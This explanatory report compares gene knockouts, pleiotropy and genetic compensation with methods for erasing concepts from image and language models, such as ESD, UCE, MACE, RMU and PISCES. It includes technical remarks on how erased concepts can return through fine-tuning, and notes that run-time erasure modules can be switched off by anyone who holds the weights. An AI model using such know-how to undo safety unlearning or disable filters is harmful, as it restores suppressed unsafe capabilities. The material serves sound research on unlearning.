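# Side effects and compensation when ablating concepts inside generative models

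## Knocking out a gene and removing a concept

Concept removal means changing a trained generative model, a program that produces pictures or text, so that it no longer produces one kind of content or contains knowledge of it. That content, called the concept, may be a person, an object, an artist's style or a field of knowledge such as virology. Developers attempt this for privacy, copyright and safety reasons, but the model often loses abilities that nobody meant to change, and the concept often comes back. Geneticists met versions of both problems when they began switching off genes to learn what each one does. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace the first report of an organism making up for a knocked-out gene to work on yeast in 1969. Biologists have since developed terms and experimental controls for such cases, and much of this work, though not all, carries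 over to neural networks.

### Genes, proteins and traits

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the information for making something a cell needs, usually a protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's entry *Gene*, which adds that scientists have long argued over the word's exact definition.

NHGRI's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022) defines the two steps from gene to protein, transcription and translation. In transcription, the cell copies the gene's DNA sequence into a single-stranded molecule called messenger RNA. In translation, a structure called the ribosome reads that copy three letters at a time and strings together the matching amino acids, which fold into the protein. A cell can make many or few RNA copies of a gene, so the gene's activity can be turned up or down as well as on or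 off.

A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence. Changing a single letter can create a premature stop signal, which makes the cell produce a shortened protein that probably does not work. A trait is a characteristic of an organism, such as eye color or blood pressure. Many traits depend on several genes and on the environment, so genes do not match traits one to one.

### Knockout and knockdown

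A knockout is a permanent change to DNA meant to eliminate a gene's function completely. In *What's the Difference Between Gene Knockdown and Gene Knockout?*, Careaga describes the usual method. An enzyme cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen site, the cell repairs the break by an error-prone process, and the errors can disable the gene.

A knockdown reduces a gene's activity but leaves the gene intact. RNA interference marks a particular messenger RNA for destruction, while CRISPR interference binds to the DNA and blocks transcription. The effect is temporary, and some of the gene's product usually remains.

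Biologists use both tools to infer what a gene does by disabling it and seeing what changes. They choose a knockdown when losing the gene outright would kill the embryo, and a knockout when leftover activity would muddy the result. But the two can give different results, and the difference is informative. El-Brolosy and Stainier collect examples from plants, yeast, fish, mice and human cells. In one, researchers knocked down the gene *Azi1* in mouse connective-tissue cells, and the cells formed far fewer cilia, the hair-like projections on a cell's surface. Cells from mice with a mutated *Azi1* formed cilia normally. To check whether the knockdown reagent was damaging something else, the researchers gave it to the mutant cells. It had no effect, so the loss of cilia in the first experiment did come from knocking down *Azi1*. That left compensation as the likely explanation for the mutants'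 normal cilia.

A knockout without a visible effect does not prove that the gene did nothing. Another gene may do the same job, or the cell may respond to the damage itself. In transcriptional adaptation, for example, the breakdown of the mutated gene's messenger RNA makes related genes more active. About 80% of yeast's protein-coding genes are not essential for growth in the laboratory, but that does not mean they are useless.

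### How an image model turns noise into a picture

Most of the research on removing concepts from image models concerns diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to clean them. During training, a program takes a picture x₀, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

The subscript t marks how far the corruption has gone, and at high t the picture is almost all noise. The network receives the mixture xₜ along with t, and has to predict the noise ε. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, which is always known because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the trainers added it themselves. No network could recover the exact noise from one corrupted picture, so it learns the best average guess, which is enough to show which direction makes the picture cleaner. This recipe goes back to *Denoising Diffusion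 Probabilistic Models* (2020), which also reports that predicting the clean picture directly gave worse samples early on.

A text-to-image model trains on pictures with captions, and the network sees the caption as well. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, lays out how such a model then generates a picture:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, that is, lists of numbers.
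2. The program draws a grid of pure random noise, which looks like television static.
3. The network predicts the noise in the grid twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
4. The program starts from the empty-prompt prediction and adds the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a number greater than 1. This step, classifier-free guidance, ties the picture more closely to the prompt and costs some variety.
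5. The program uses the result to make the grid slightly less noisy, then goes back to step 3.

The loop runs from a few dozen to about a thousand times. Broad structure appears before fine detail, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls coarse-to-fine refinement. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the grid is a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands it into pixels at the end.

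The prompt has to get into the network somewhere, and for concept removal the place matters. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, used a mechanism called cross-attention. Each location in the developing picture produces a vector called a query (Q). Each token of the prompt, a word or part of a word, produces a key (K) and a value (V). The layer compares every query with every key, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and gives each location the corresponding mixture of values:

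softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. A region that is turning into an animal might put most of its weight on "cat" and so take in whatever the value for "cat" contains. Each cross-attention layer computes the keys and values from the text alone, using two grids of learned numbers. Editing those grids changes what "cat" contributes to every picture the model makes, which makes them an appealing target. Newer image models often have other designs, but research on removal still relies on this one. For example, the removal method *ForceForget* (2026) works on Stable Diffusion, which has cross-attention layers.

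### How a language model picks the next token

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Inside a transformer each token of the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule in a form that amounts to this:

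stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head weights earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one and copies information from them. The heads use queries, keys and values as in an image model's cross-attention, but here all three come from the text. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform each token's stream separately, and they seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" into the stream of the token "Bridge", and an MLP layer combines the two into a representation of the landmark. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives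 each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every attention head and MLP layer. A researcher can remove one term and see what happens. But later layers also take the stream as input, so removing a term changes their outputs too.

### Fine-tuning

The numbers a model learns in training are its weights. They stay fixed while it runs, whereas the activations, the numbers it computes along the way, exist only for the input at hand. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on a small batch of examples, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

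new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from a trained model and run on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A dozen photographs can teach an image model a new face. Fine-tuning can also remove a concept, for instance by training the model to predict the same noise when the prompt names the concept as it would have predicted without the name. The updates depend only on the error, so if the error measures only the unwanted concept, fine-tuning can change weights that also serve something valuable. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model again afterwards, for any purpose.

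### Removal, suppression and ablation

"Removing" a concept can mean several things. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model's weights and suppressing it in the model's outputs. A model has no equivalent of a database row to delete, because training spreads the effect of each example over many weights that also encode other things. The only sure way to remove a training example is to train a new model from scratch without it, which is usually too expensive for large models.

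Even retraining a model without chosen examples only guarantees that those examples had no influence on it. If a developer deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman and retrains from scratch, the new model may still draw something close to Spiderman by generalizing from pictures of people in Halloween costumes. The developer could also delete comic books, spiders and everything red and blue, but that would remove much more than Spiderman from what the model learns. Concepts have no natural boundaries in the training data, so somebody has to decide which examples to include in the deletion.

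Suppression aims only to make the unwanted output less likely. A filter outside the model can do this without changing any weights. Bogen and colleagues also count most methods that edit or retrain the model as suppression, because these do not guarantee that the information is gone. That includes nearly everything called concept erasure in image models and much of what is called unlearning in language models. Such methods may still remove information, but developers usually test them by prompting the model and checking its answers, and a model can pass that test either because it lacks the knowledge or because it does not express it. Further training is one way to distinguish the two cases, so the return of a concept is informative as well as a nuisance.

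Ablation has a different purpose, which is to learn what a part of the network contributes. A researcher switches off a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction (a particular pattern across the numbers in the stream), usually by setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that zeroing can itself be disruptive, because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero there. The weights typically stay the same, and the part works again on the next run. Ablation also doesn't show how well a model could have done if it had never had the part. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) measured the damage without retraining, so its results show the network's sensitivity to a sudden loss. Such measurements can be too low because of self-repair, in which later parts of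 the network make up for the missing one during the same run.

The term "concept erasure" has two meanings. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), it means ablating an activation to remove information about a concept, which is an experiment on a running model. In work on image models, it means a lasting change to the model, and this report uses it in that sense from here on.

### The comparison

The table pairs terms from the two fields. A paralog is a gene that arose by duplication of another gene in the same genome and often keeps part of that gene's function. A backup component is a part of a network that can take over some of another part's work.

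| Genetics | Neural network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Component, such as an attention head | A gene encodes a product; a component does the calculation itself |
| Trait | Ability | A trait develops over a lifetime; a model computes its answer afresh on each run |
| Knockout | Concept erasure or unlearning | A knockout starts from a known gene; erasure starts from an ability and has to find the weights |
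| Paralog | Backup component | Paralogs descend from one ancestral gene; backups need no common origin |
| Later generations | Later training | Mutations arise without regard to need; gradient descent computes each change from the error |

The table can suggest what to look for in a network and which control to run, but networks have no genes, so the table alone doesn't establish anything about them. The *Azi1* researchers ran such a control when they tested their reagent on cells that already lacked the working gene.

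The third row is the most debatable. Knockout and erasure belong together because both permanently alter the stored material. As an experiment, though, a knockout looks more like ablation, because in both cases the researcher disables a chosen part and observes what fails. Ablation also resembles knockdown in that it is temporary and leaves the stored original unchanged, although, unlike knockdown, it can silence its target completely. An animal that carries a knockout from conception can adjust to the missing gene throughout its development, whereas a network is ablated after training, so a model trained from scratch without the component is the closer equivalent.

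Some interpretability researchers have themselves compared ablation to gene knockout. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes deleting an attention head's contribution as "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout experiment, but does not extend the comparison to erasure, paralogs or later generations. *Unboxing the Black Box* gives "knockout" as another name for ablation but makes no argument from genetics. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) also uses biological language, but its parallels are with damage to animal brains.

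## How concepts are removed from image and language models

Erasing a concept requires deciding which weights to change and what the model should do instead when a prompt names the concept. The second decision distinguishes existing methods better. Many methods redirect the concept to a substitute, so that the prompt "a street in the style of Van Gogh" produces an ordinary street. Others weaken the concept's influence without specifying a replacement, and a few delete parts of the network. Deletion is closest to a gene knockout, and weakening is closest to a knockdown. Redirection is neither, because it would correspond to a gene that stays in the DNA but makes a different protein.

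### Redirection to a substitute

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, dates from 2023, and researchers still compare new methods with it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted a model that produces a picture x less often the more strongly x shows the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that the picture shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns that probability into a ratio between the model's distribution of pictures with the prompt c and its distribution without a prompt. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, the slope of the logarithm of such a distribution, so dividing probabilities becomes subtracting noise predictions:

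target = ε_old(xₜ, t) − η [ε_old(xₜ, c, t) − ε_old(xₜ, t)]

The term without c is the prediction for an empty prompt. The bracket is the same difference that classifier-free guidance adds to steer a picture towards its prompt, but ESD subtracts it. Training then goes as follows:

1. The developer copies the model and freezes the copy.
2. The model under training partly denoises a picture, using the concept's name as the prompt. Nobody has to collect any images.
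3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, with the name and with an empty prompt.
4. A program combines the two predictions into the target.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the model so that its own prediction for the name comes closer to the target.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the error as the average squared distance ‖ε_new(xₜ, c, t) − target‖². If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 at one point in the picture with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, then with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. This target pushes the prediction past 0.2, away from the concept, while a target of 0.2 would only make the model treat the name like an empty prompt. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, describes ESD as mapping the concept to a blank prompt, but by this formula that is exactly true only when η is 0.

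The choice of weights to train affects how widely a concept is removed. Cross-attention layers depend directly on the words of the prompt, while the other layers help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him. ESD-u trains the other layers and also removes traces of his style from other painters' pictures. Gandikota and colleagues therefore use ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which a model can produce from prompts that don't mention it.

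ESD needs a training run. UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, needs none, because it solves for the new weights directly. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn the text into keys and values. Let W_old be one of these matrices and W its replacement. The set E holds the text embeddings cᵢ (vectors from the text encoder) of the concepts to erase, and P holds the embeddings cⱼ of concepts to keep. For each concept in E the developer picks a substitute c\*, such as "art" for the name of a living artist, and computes what the old matrix makes of it, vᵢ\* = W_old c\*. The new matrix should minimize

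Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The erase term is small when the unwanted name gives the substitute's output. The preserve term is small when the other names give the same output as before. Both terms are quadratic in W, so the minimum is where the derivative is zero:

W (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E vᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left gives the closed-form solution:

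W = (Σ_E vᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space, so the version in *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes a third term to guarantee an inverse.

UCE differs from its predecessor TIME by including a preserve term. TIME penalized any change to the matrix equally, so an edit that made the model depict doctors as women could do the same to teachers, because one matrix handles both words and their embeddings are similar. With UCE, a developer can add "teacher" to a list of concepts to keep. The edit doesn't change the weights of any layers outside cross-attention, including those that turn the incoming values into brushstrokes and faces.

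In a language model, researchers can substitute ignorance for the removed concept. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) combines 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with a method for unlearning such knowledge. In the first version of the method, the researchers ran the original model on "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by the same keyword, and subtracted the expert prompt's activations from the novice prompt's. They then fine-tuned the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction.

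The method that became standard, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), drops the novice and pushes the activations towards a random vector. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss, which with slightly different letters is

L = E_forget ‖h_new(x) − s·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

Here h is the activation vector at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of a text x, and u is a random unit vector drawn once, before training. The scalar s sets how far training pushes h, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Training teaches the layer to produce the same meaningless vector for every text in the forget set, while keeping its original output for texts in the retain set.

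Two choices in *The WMDP Benchmark* affect what such training preserves. The researchers found that updating the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, so all later layers kept their original weights. They used general text from Wikipedia as the retain set, because text close to the hazardous subjects could reteach the model what they were trying to remove.

Dang and colleagues found that the random vector works because the later layers turn it into low-confidence token scores, so the model answers wrongly or produces nonsense. They also found that the forget term fails to converge when the activations are longer than s, which makes RMU weak in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales s to the length of the activations. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses RMU and Adaptive RMU as its main baselines.

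ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) returns to the novice and the expert, but applies them to the model's output. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, define the distribution that the edited model should have for the next token:

P_target(token) ∝ P(token) × [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

All three probabilities come from running the original model on the same text with no prefix, with a prefix such as "This text is written by a novice", and with the matching expert prefix. The method divides probabilities as ESD does, but for tokens. Suppose that in a text about Harry Potter, the token "Hogwarts" has a probability of 0.6 with no prefix, 0.8 with the expert prefix and 0.1 with the novice prefix. With η = 1, its new score is 0.6 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.075. If the probabilities for "school" are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in the same order, its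 score is 0.1 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.3, so the target makes "school" four times as likely as "Hogwarts".

Training minimizes a weighted sum of an erase loss and a retain loss. The erase loss compares the edited model with this target on the forget set, and the retain loss compares it with the original model on other text. Small models tend to become incoherent when a prompt concerns the erased subject, so for them ELM adds a fluency loss, computed on text generated from the target distribution. Training changes only small LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which ELM places on early layers. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the original matrix W, which stays frozen. In one 7-billion-parameter model, ELM lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.7%, and RMU lowered it to 30.5%. Guessing gives 25%.

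### Reduced activity

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to unlearn something. Ordinary training lowers a language model's error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent takes the same gradient on the forget set and steps the other way. A retain term pulls against it:

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

Because L subtracts the error on the forget set, minimizing L raises that error while keeping the error on the retain set low. When the probability of a token falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the error rises from 0.7 to 3.0, and a further fall to 0.005 raises it to 5.3. The error has no upper limit, so the forget term keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. The formula also doesn't specify which tokens should gain the probability that the unwanted ones lose. Gandikota and colleagues designed ELM partly in response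 to these problems. They describe gradient reversal as unstable and broadly damaging, and attribute the weakness of earlier methods to the lack of a defined target.

Attention is a narrower place to intervene in an image model. *EMMA* describes Forget-Me-Not, an early method that trains the attention scores for the concept's tokens towards zero without specifying a replacement. MACE, short for Mass Concept Erasure, builds on a similar idea and can remove up to 100 concepts from one model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *MACE* that suppressing the concept's name alone is not enough. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, each token takes in information from the tokens before it, so every token after "puppy" in a prompt, including the end marker, carries some information about the puppy. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end marker, Stable Diffusion still drew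 a puppy. MACE therefore works in three stages.

The method first redirects the words that surround the concept's name in a prompt. A closed-form edit much like UCE's changes the key and value matrices so that the other words in a prompt about an airplane produce the keys and values they would produce if the prompt were about the sky. The word "airplane" itself keeps its old output at this stage.

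Next comes the name. The developer generates eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks where the object appears in each. A LoRA adapter then learns to minimize

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention map for one of the concept's tokens (how strongly each location attends to it), M is the mask from the segmentation program, and ⊙ multiplies them location by location. The sum runs over the tokens and the layers. The parts of the picture where the object would appear stop attending to its name. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps, because the early ones settle only that the picture will show a face. Weakening "Paul Walker" at that stage would also affect every other Paul.

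Each concept gets its own adapter, but adding a hundred adapters together makes them interfere with one another. The last stage therefore solves another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that reproduces each adapter's output on its own concept and the original output on everything else. Only the key and value matrices differ from those in the original model.

### Deletion of a part

Pruning comes from a different tradition. Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster, by setting the least useful weights to zero. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, turned the procedure round and removed the weights most useful for an unwanted concept. They worked on the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion, which are the image model's equivalent of MLP layers. For Van Gogh, the method goes like this:

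1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat".
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations that enter the second matrix of each feed-forward layer.
3. Give each weight in that matrix an importance score for each set: the size of the weight times the overall size of the activations it multiplies.
4. Mark a weight if its Van Gogh score is among the top k% in its row and is also higher than its score for the plain prompts.
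5. Repeat this for the early denoising steps (ten out of fifty usually suffice), and set to zero every weight marked at any of them.

Chavhan and colleagues call the marked weights "skilled neurons", although each is a single number in a matrix. The comparison in the fourth step is meant to preserve the model's ability to draw the cat, since a weight that matters equally for both prompts probably helps to draw the animal. The method sets about 0.12% of the model's weights to zero and requires no training.

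Selective pruning removes whole neurons from a language model. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, observed that most neurons have activations near zero most of the time, and took departures from zero as a sign of importance. For a neuron n, with activation z(d) on an input d from a data set D, their usual measure is the average absolute activation:

I(D, n) = average of |z(d)| over D

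score(n) = I(forget set, n) / (I(retain set, n) + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The program deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. It then recomputes all the scores on the pruned model and deletes again. Pochinkov and Schoots repeat the process because, when one part of the model is removed, a "backup" part often takes over its task, a pattern also familiar to geneticists. They tested the method by trying to remove programming ability. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family, pruning cut accuracy on computer code by about 80% and accuracy on general text by 20%.

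A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated concepts, and one concept usually involves many neurons. Projection avoids the problem by deleting a direction instead of a neuron. If the unit vector d is the direction along which the activations h vary with the concept, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · d) d

The product h · d measures how far h extends along d, and the formula subtracts that much. With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Developers usually apply the operation while the model runs, which leaves the weights unchanged. To make it permanent for a layer that writes to the stream, a developer can multiply the layer's output matrix by (I − ddᵀ) so that the layer can no longer write along d. The earliest uses targeted attributes such as gender bias in word vectors. Projection removes only what the model encodes along d, so the result depends on whether a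 single direction captures the concept.

PISCES carries this approach into the weights and uses many directions. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that the output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = Σ aᵢvᵢ

The activations aᵢ depend on the input, while the vectors vᵢ are rows of a weight matrix. To split each vector into meaningful pieces, PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a very large stock. The steps are:

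1. For each feature, compute which tokens it makes more or less likely. Select the features whose tokens mostly belong to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. Split every MLP vector into features, and find the strongest value m̂ that each selected feature reaches in any vector.
3. Choose for editing only the vectors in which a selected feature reaches at least a fraction τ of m̂. Each rewrite introduces small errors, and editing every vector would let them add up.
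4. In those vectors, replace the feature's value with −μm̂.
5. Rebuild the vectors and write them back into the weight matrix.

In PISCES, setting μ to 0 in the fourth step would only delete the concept from the vector. A positive μ also makes the vector push against the concept, as ESD's target does in an image model. PISCES reduced accuracy on open questions about the erased concept to as little as 7.7% of its original level. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which extends erasure to the model's embeddings, describes PISCES as a method for suppressing the generation of a concept and finds that it works most clearly on open-ended questions. A model that cannot produce an answer unaided may still pick it from a list.

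### Practice in 2026

Most of the methods above date from 2023 to 2025, but gradient ascent and projection are older. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses ESD and UCE as baselines. Much of the recent work on image models either avoids training or makes erasing many concepts more efficient.

ActErase changes no weights at all. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, run the model on a prompt with the unwanted concept and on an unrelated prompt, and compare the activations in the feed-forward layers. A mask M marks the places that matter for the unrelated prompt and matter even more for the unwanted one. Whenever the model runs afterwards, the program swaps in stored values at those places:

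x_patched = M ⊙ x_average + (1 − M) ⊙ x_target

Here x_target is the activation from the current prompt, and x_average is the stored average from the unrelated prompt. This is redirection during the run. Sun and colleagues generated pictures from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found 665 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 182 after UCE, 123 after ESD, 33 after ConceptPrune and 6 with ActErase. But ActErase protects only a model that its developer runs. Anyone who has the model can switch off the module in interventions of this type, as Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*.

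Tu and colleagues change the weights, but they stop treating concepts one at a time. A language model sorts the concepts to be erased into groups under a common parent, for example macaw and bald eagle under "bird". Each group shares one adapter, which learns to suppress attention as in MACE. Outside the masked regions, ordinary denoising training continues. The danger is that erasing many birds also erases "bird", so the researchers constrain the adapter, which they call SuPLoRA. A layer with an adapter computes

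output = Wh + ABh

where h is the input and A and B are the two thin matrices. Before training, the researchers choose B so that its rows are at right angles to the space that represents "bird", and then they freeze it. For an input in that space Bh is zero, so the adapter adds nothing, whatever A has learned.

SPEED, another method from 2026, applies the same algebra to a closed-form edit. It redirects each concept to a substitute, as UCE does, but restricts the change ΔW to the null space of the retained concepts, where ΔW c = 0 for every retained embedding c. This constraint rules out any change to the retained concepts, whereas UCE only penalizes such changes and may allow a small one in exchange for better erasure. Neither method guarantees that concepts missing from the retained list will be preserved.

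Removal methods also need some adjustments for newer image generators. Many of these generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move towards a clean one. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss that uses velocities instead of noise predictions. It also covers DVE, a training-free method that finds the direction of an unwanted concept by taking the difference between the velocities for that concept and for a substitute. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE can be applied to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. MACE does not work on models that generate a picture token by token, because it depends on a denoising schedule.

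### Why few of these are knockouts

The table sorts the methods by what they do to the concept.

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention layers, or all the others | The layers it does not train | Redirection, past the empty prompt |
| UCE | Key and value matrices | All other layers | Redirection to a named substitute |
| MACE | Key and value matrices | All other layers | Reduced activity, with redirection of neighbouring words |
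| ConceptPrune | About 0.12% of weights | All other weights | Deletion |
| Gradient ascent | Potentially every weight | Nothing for certain | Reduced activity |
| RMU | A few layers | The later layers | Redirection to a random vector |
| ELM | Adapters on early layers | The original matrices | Redirection to a novice's answer |
| Selective pruning | Whole neurons | All other neurons | Deletion |
| PISCES | Selected MLP vectors | Attention and the other vectors | Deletion of directions, or reversal if μ > 0 |
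| Projection | One direction in the activations | Usually all weights | Deletion of a direction |
| ActErase | Activations during a run | All weights | Redirection |
| SuPLoRA | One adapter per group | The original matrices | Reduced activity |

A knockout is permanent, whereas the changes made by ActErase and run-time projection last only while the program applies them. Redirection changes the weights permanently but does not aim to delete anything. After a UCE edit, the name "Van Gogh" produces a generic painting, but the layers that could paint in his style keep their original weights. RMU also leaves the later layers unchanged, but they receive a meaningless input whenever the subject comes up.

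*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* makes the stronger claim that ESD removes the concept from the parameters and so makes the weights safe to distribute. The training objective does not support this, because it measures only what the model predicts when the prompt names the concept. A low loss could mean that the model has lost its knowledge of the concept, or only that it no longer expresses that knowledge.

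Of the removal methods, selective pruning best fits the term "knockout", because a neuron whose weights are all zero has no function left and the change is permanent. But deleting neurons does not necessarily remove the concept. Geneticists can call a knockout complete when the gene no longer works, even if the animal looks normal, whereas developers judge an erasure by the model's behavior. A model pruned to remove coding ability passes if it stops writing code, regardless of which neurons they deleted. Developers also choose neurons by their activity on sample texts, which is only a correlation. A neuron may be active on code without being necessary for it, and a backup neuron that was inactive on the samples gets a low score and is not deleted in the first round.

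## Pleiotropy and shared representations

When a developer deletes a neuron because it is active on computer code, the model also loses anything else that the neuron helped with. Genes pose the same problem. When one gene affects several distinct traits, which is called pleiotropy, disabling it changes all of them. The mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, for example, mainly damage the lungs but also make men infertile. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives two reasons to expect pleiotropy to be common. Organisms have many more traits than genes, so at least some genes must affect more than one trait. The parts of an organism also interact so much that a mutation is very unlikely to change only one trait.

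### How many traits a gene affects

To measure pleiotropy, biologists knock out one gene at a time, measure the same list of traits in every mutant, and count the traits that differ significantly from normal. By convention they use complete knockouts, because a milder mutation may impair only some of a gene's functions. Zhang reports such counts from a 2010 analysis of three species. The worm data came from knockdowns by RNA interference, and the data for the other two species came mostly from knockouts.

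| Organism | Type of trait | Traits on the list | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Cell shape and structure | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast | Growth in different environments | 22 | 2 |
| Yeast | Physiological functions listed in a database | 120 | 1 |
| Nematode worm | Early development of the embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse | Body form and physiology | 308 | 6 |

On average, a gene therefore affected between 1% and 9% of the traits on the list. The distribution was very uneven and roughly L-shaped in every data set, with most genes affecting few traits and a small number affecting many.

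The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium has since knocked out thousands more genes, and it doesn't choose tests based on what it expects a gene to do. It usually examines seven males and seven females per gene, takes about 153 measurements from each mouse, and accepts a difference only at a significance level of 0.0001. Of the 7,590 genes counted in *Pleiotropy data resource as a primer for investigating co-morbidities/multi-morbidities* (Muñoz-Fuentes, Haselimashhadi and colleagues, 2021), 1,491 affected one trait and 4,862 (64%) affected two or more. The paper gives the latter share as 77%, which is correct only for genes with at least one recorded effect. Most of the 4,862 affected at least two body systems, although some systems, such as blood and immunity, overlap.

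In *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome*, Powell, Simon and colleagues (2023) examined 3,268 of the consortium's knockouts. They found no significant deviation in 11.3%, one in 19.3% and more than one in 69.4%. In wild mice, genes whose knockouts changed more traits carried fewer protein-altering variants, which suggests that natural selection had removed such variants. The extra effects are therefore probably not just false positives from testing many traits.

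A gene can have several effects because its protein has several molecular functions, or because the cell uses one function in several processes. Serum albumin, a blood protein, binds fatty acids and also takes part in the oxidation of nitric oxide. The product of the yeast gene *HIS7*, by contrast, performs the same chemical step in making histidine, an amino acid, and in making purines, which are components of DNA. Zhang describes a 2006 comparison in which yeast genes with broader effects on growth took part in more biological processes but had no more molecular functions than other genes. At least in yeast, then, the usual cause seems to be one function that many processes share.

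One effect of a mutation can also cause another. The sickle cell mutation deforms red blood cells, which then block small vessels and deprive organs of blood. By contrast, mutations in the human gene *CryAB* are associated with both cataracts and heart disease because the gene seems to have unrelated functions in the eye and the heart. Zhang gives a test for telling the two cases apart. If a mutation raises blood pressure and shortens life, one can compare the lifespans of mutants and non-mutants with similar blood pressure. If the difference disappears, the mutation shortened life entirely by raising blood pressure.

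### What the counts leave out

Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, argue that the L shape depends heavily on which genes researchers include. The counts above exclude the yeast deletion collection's 1,105 essential genes, whose loss kills the cell. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait on the list, so including these genes adds a second peak at the maximum and makes the distribution look like a U.

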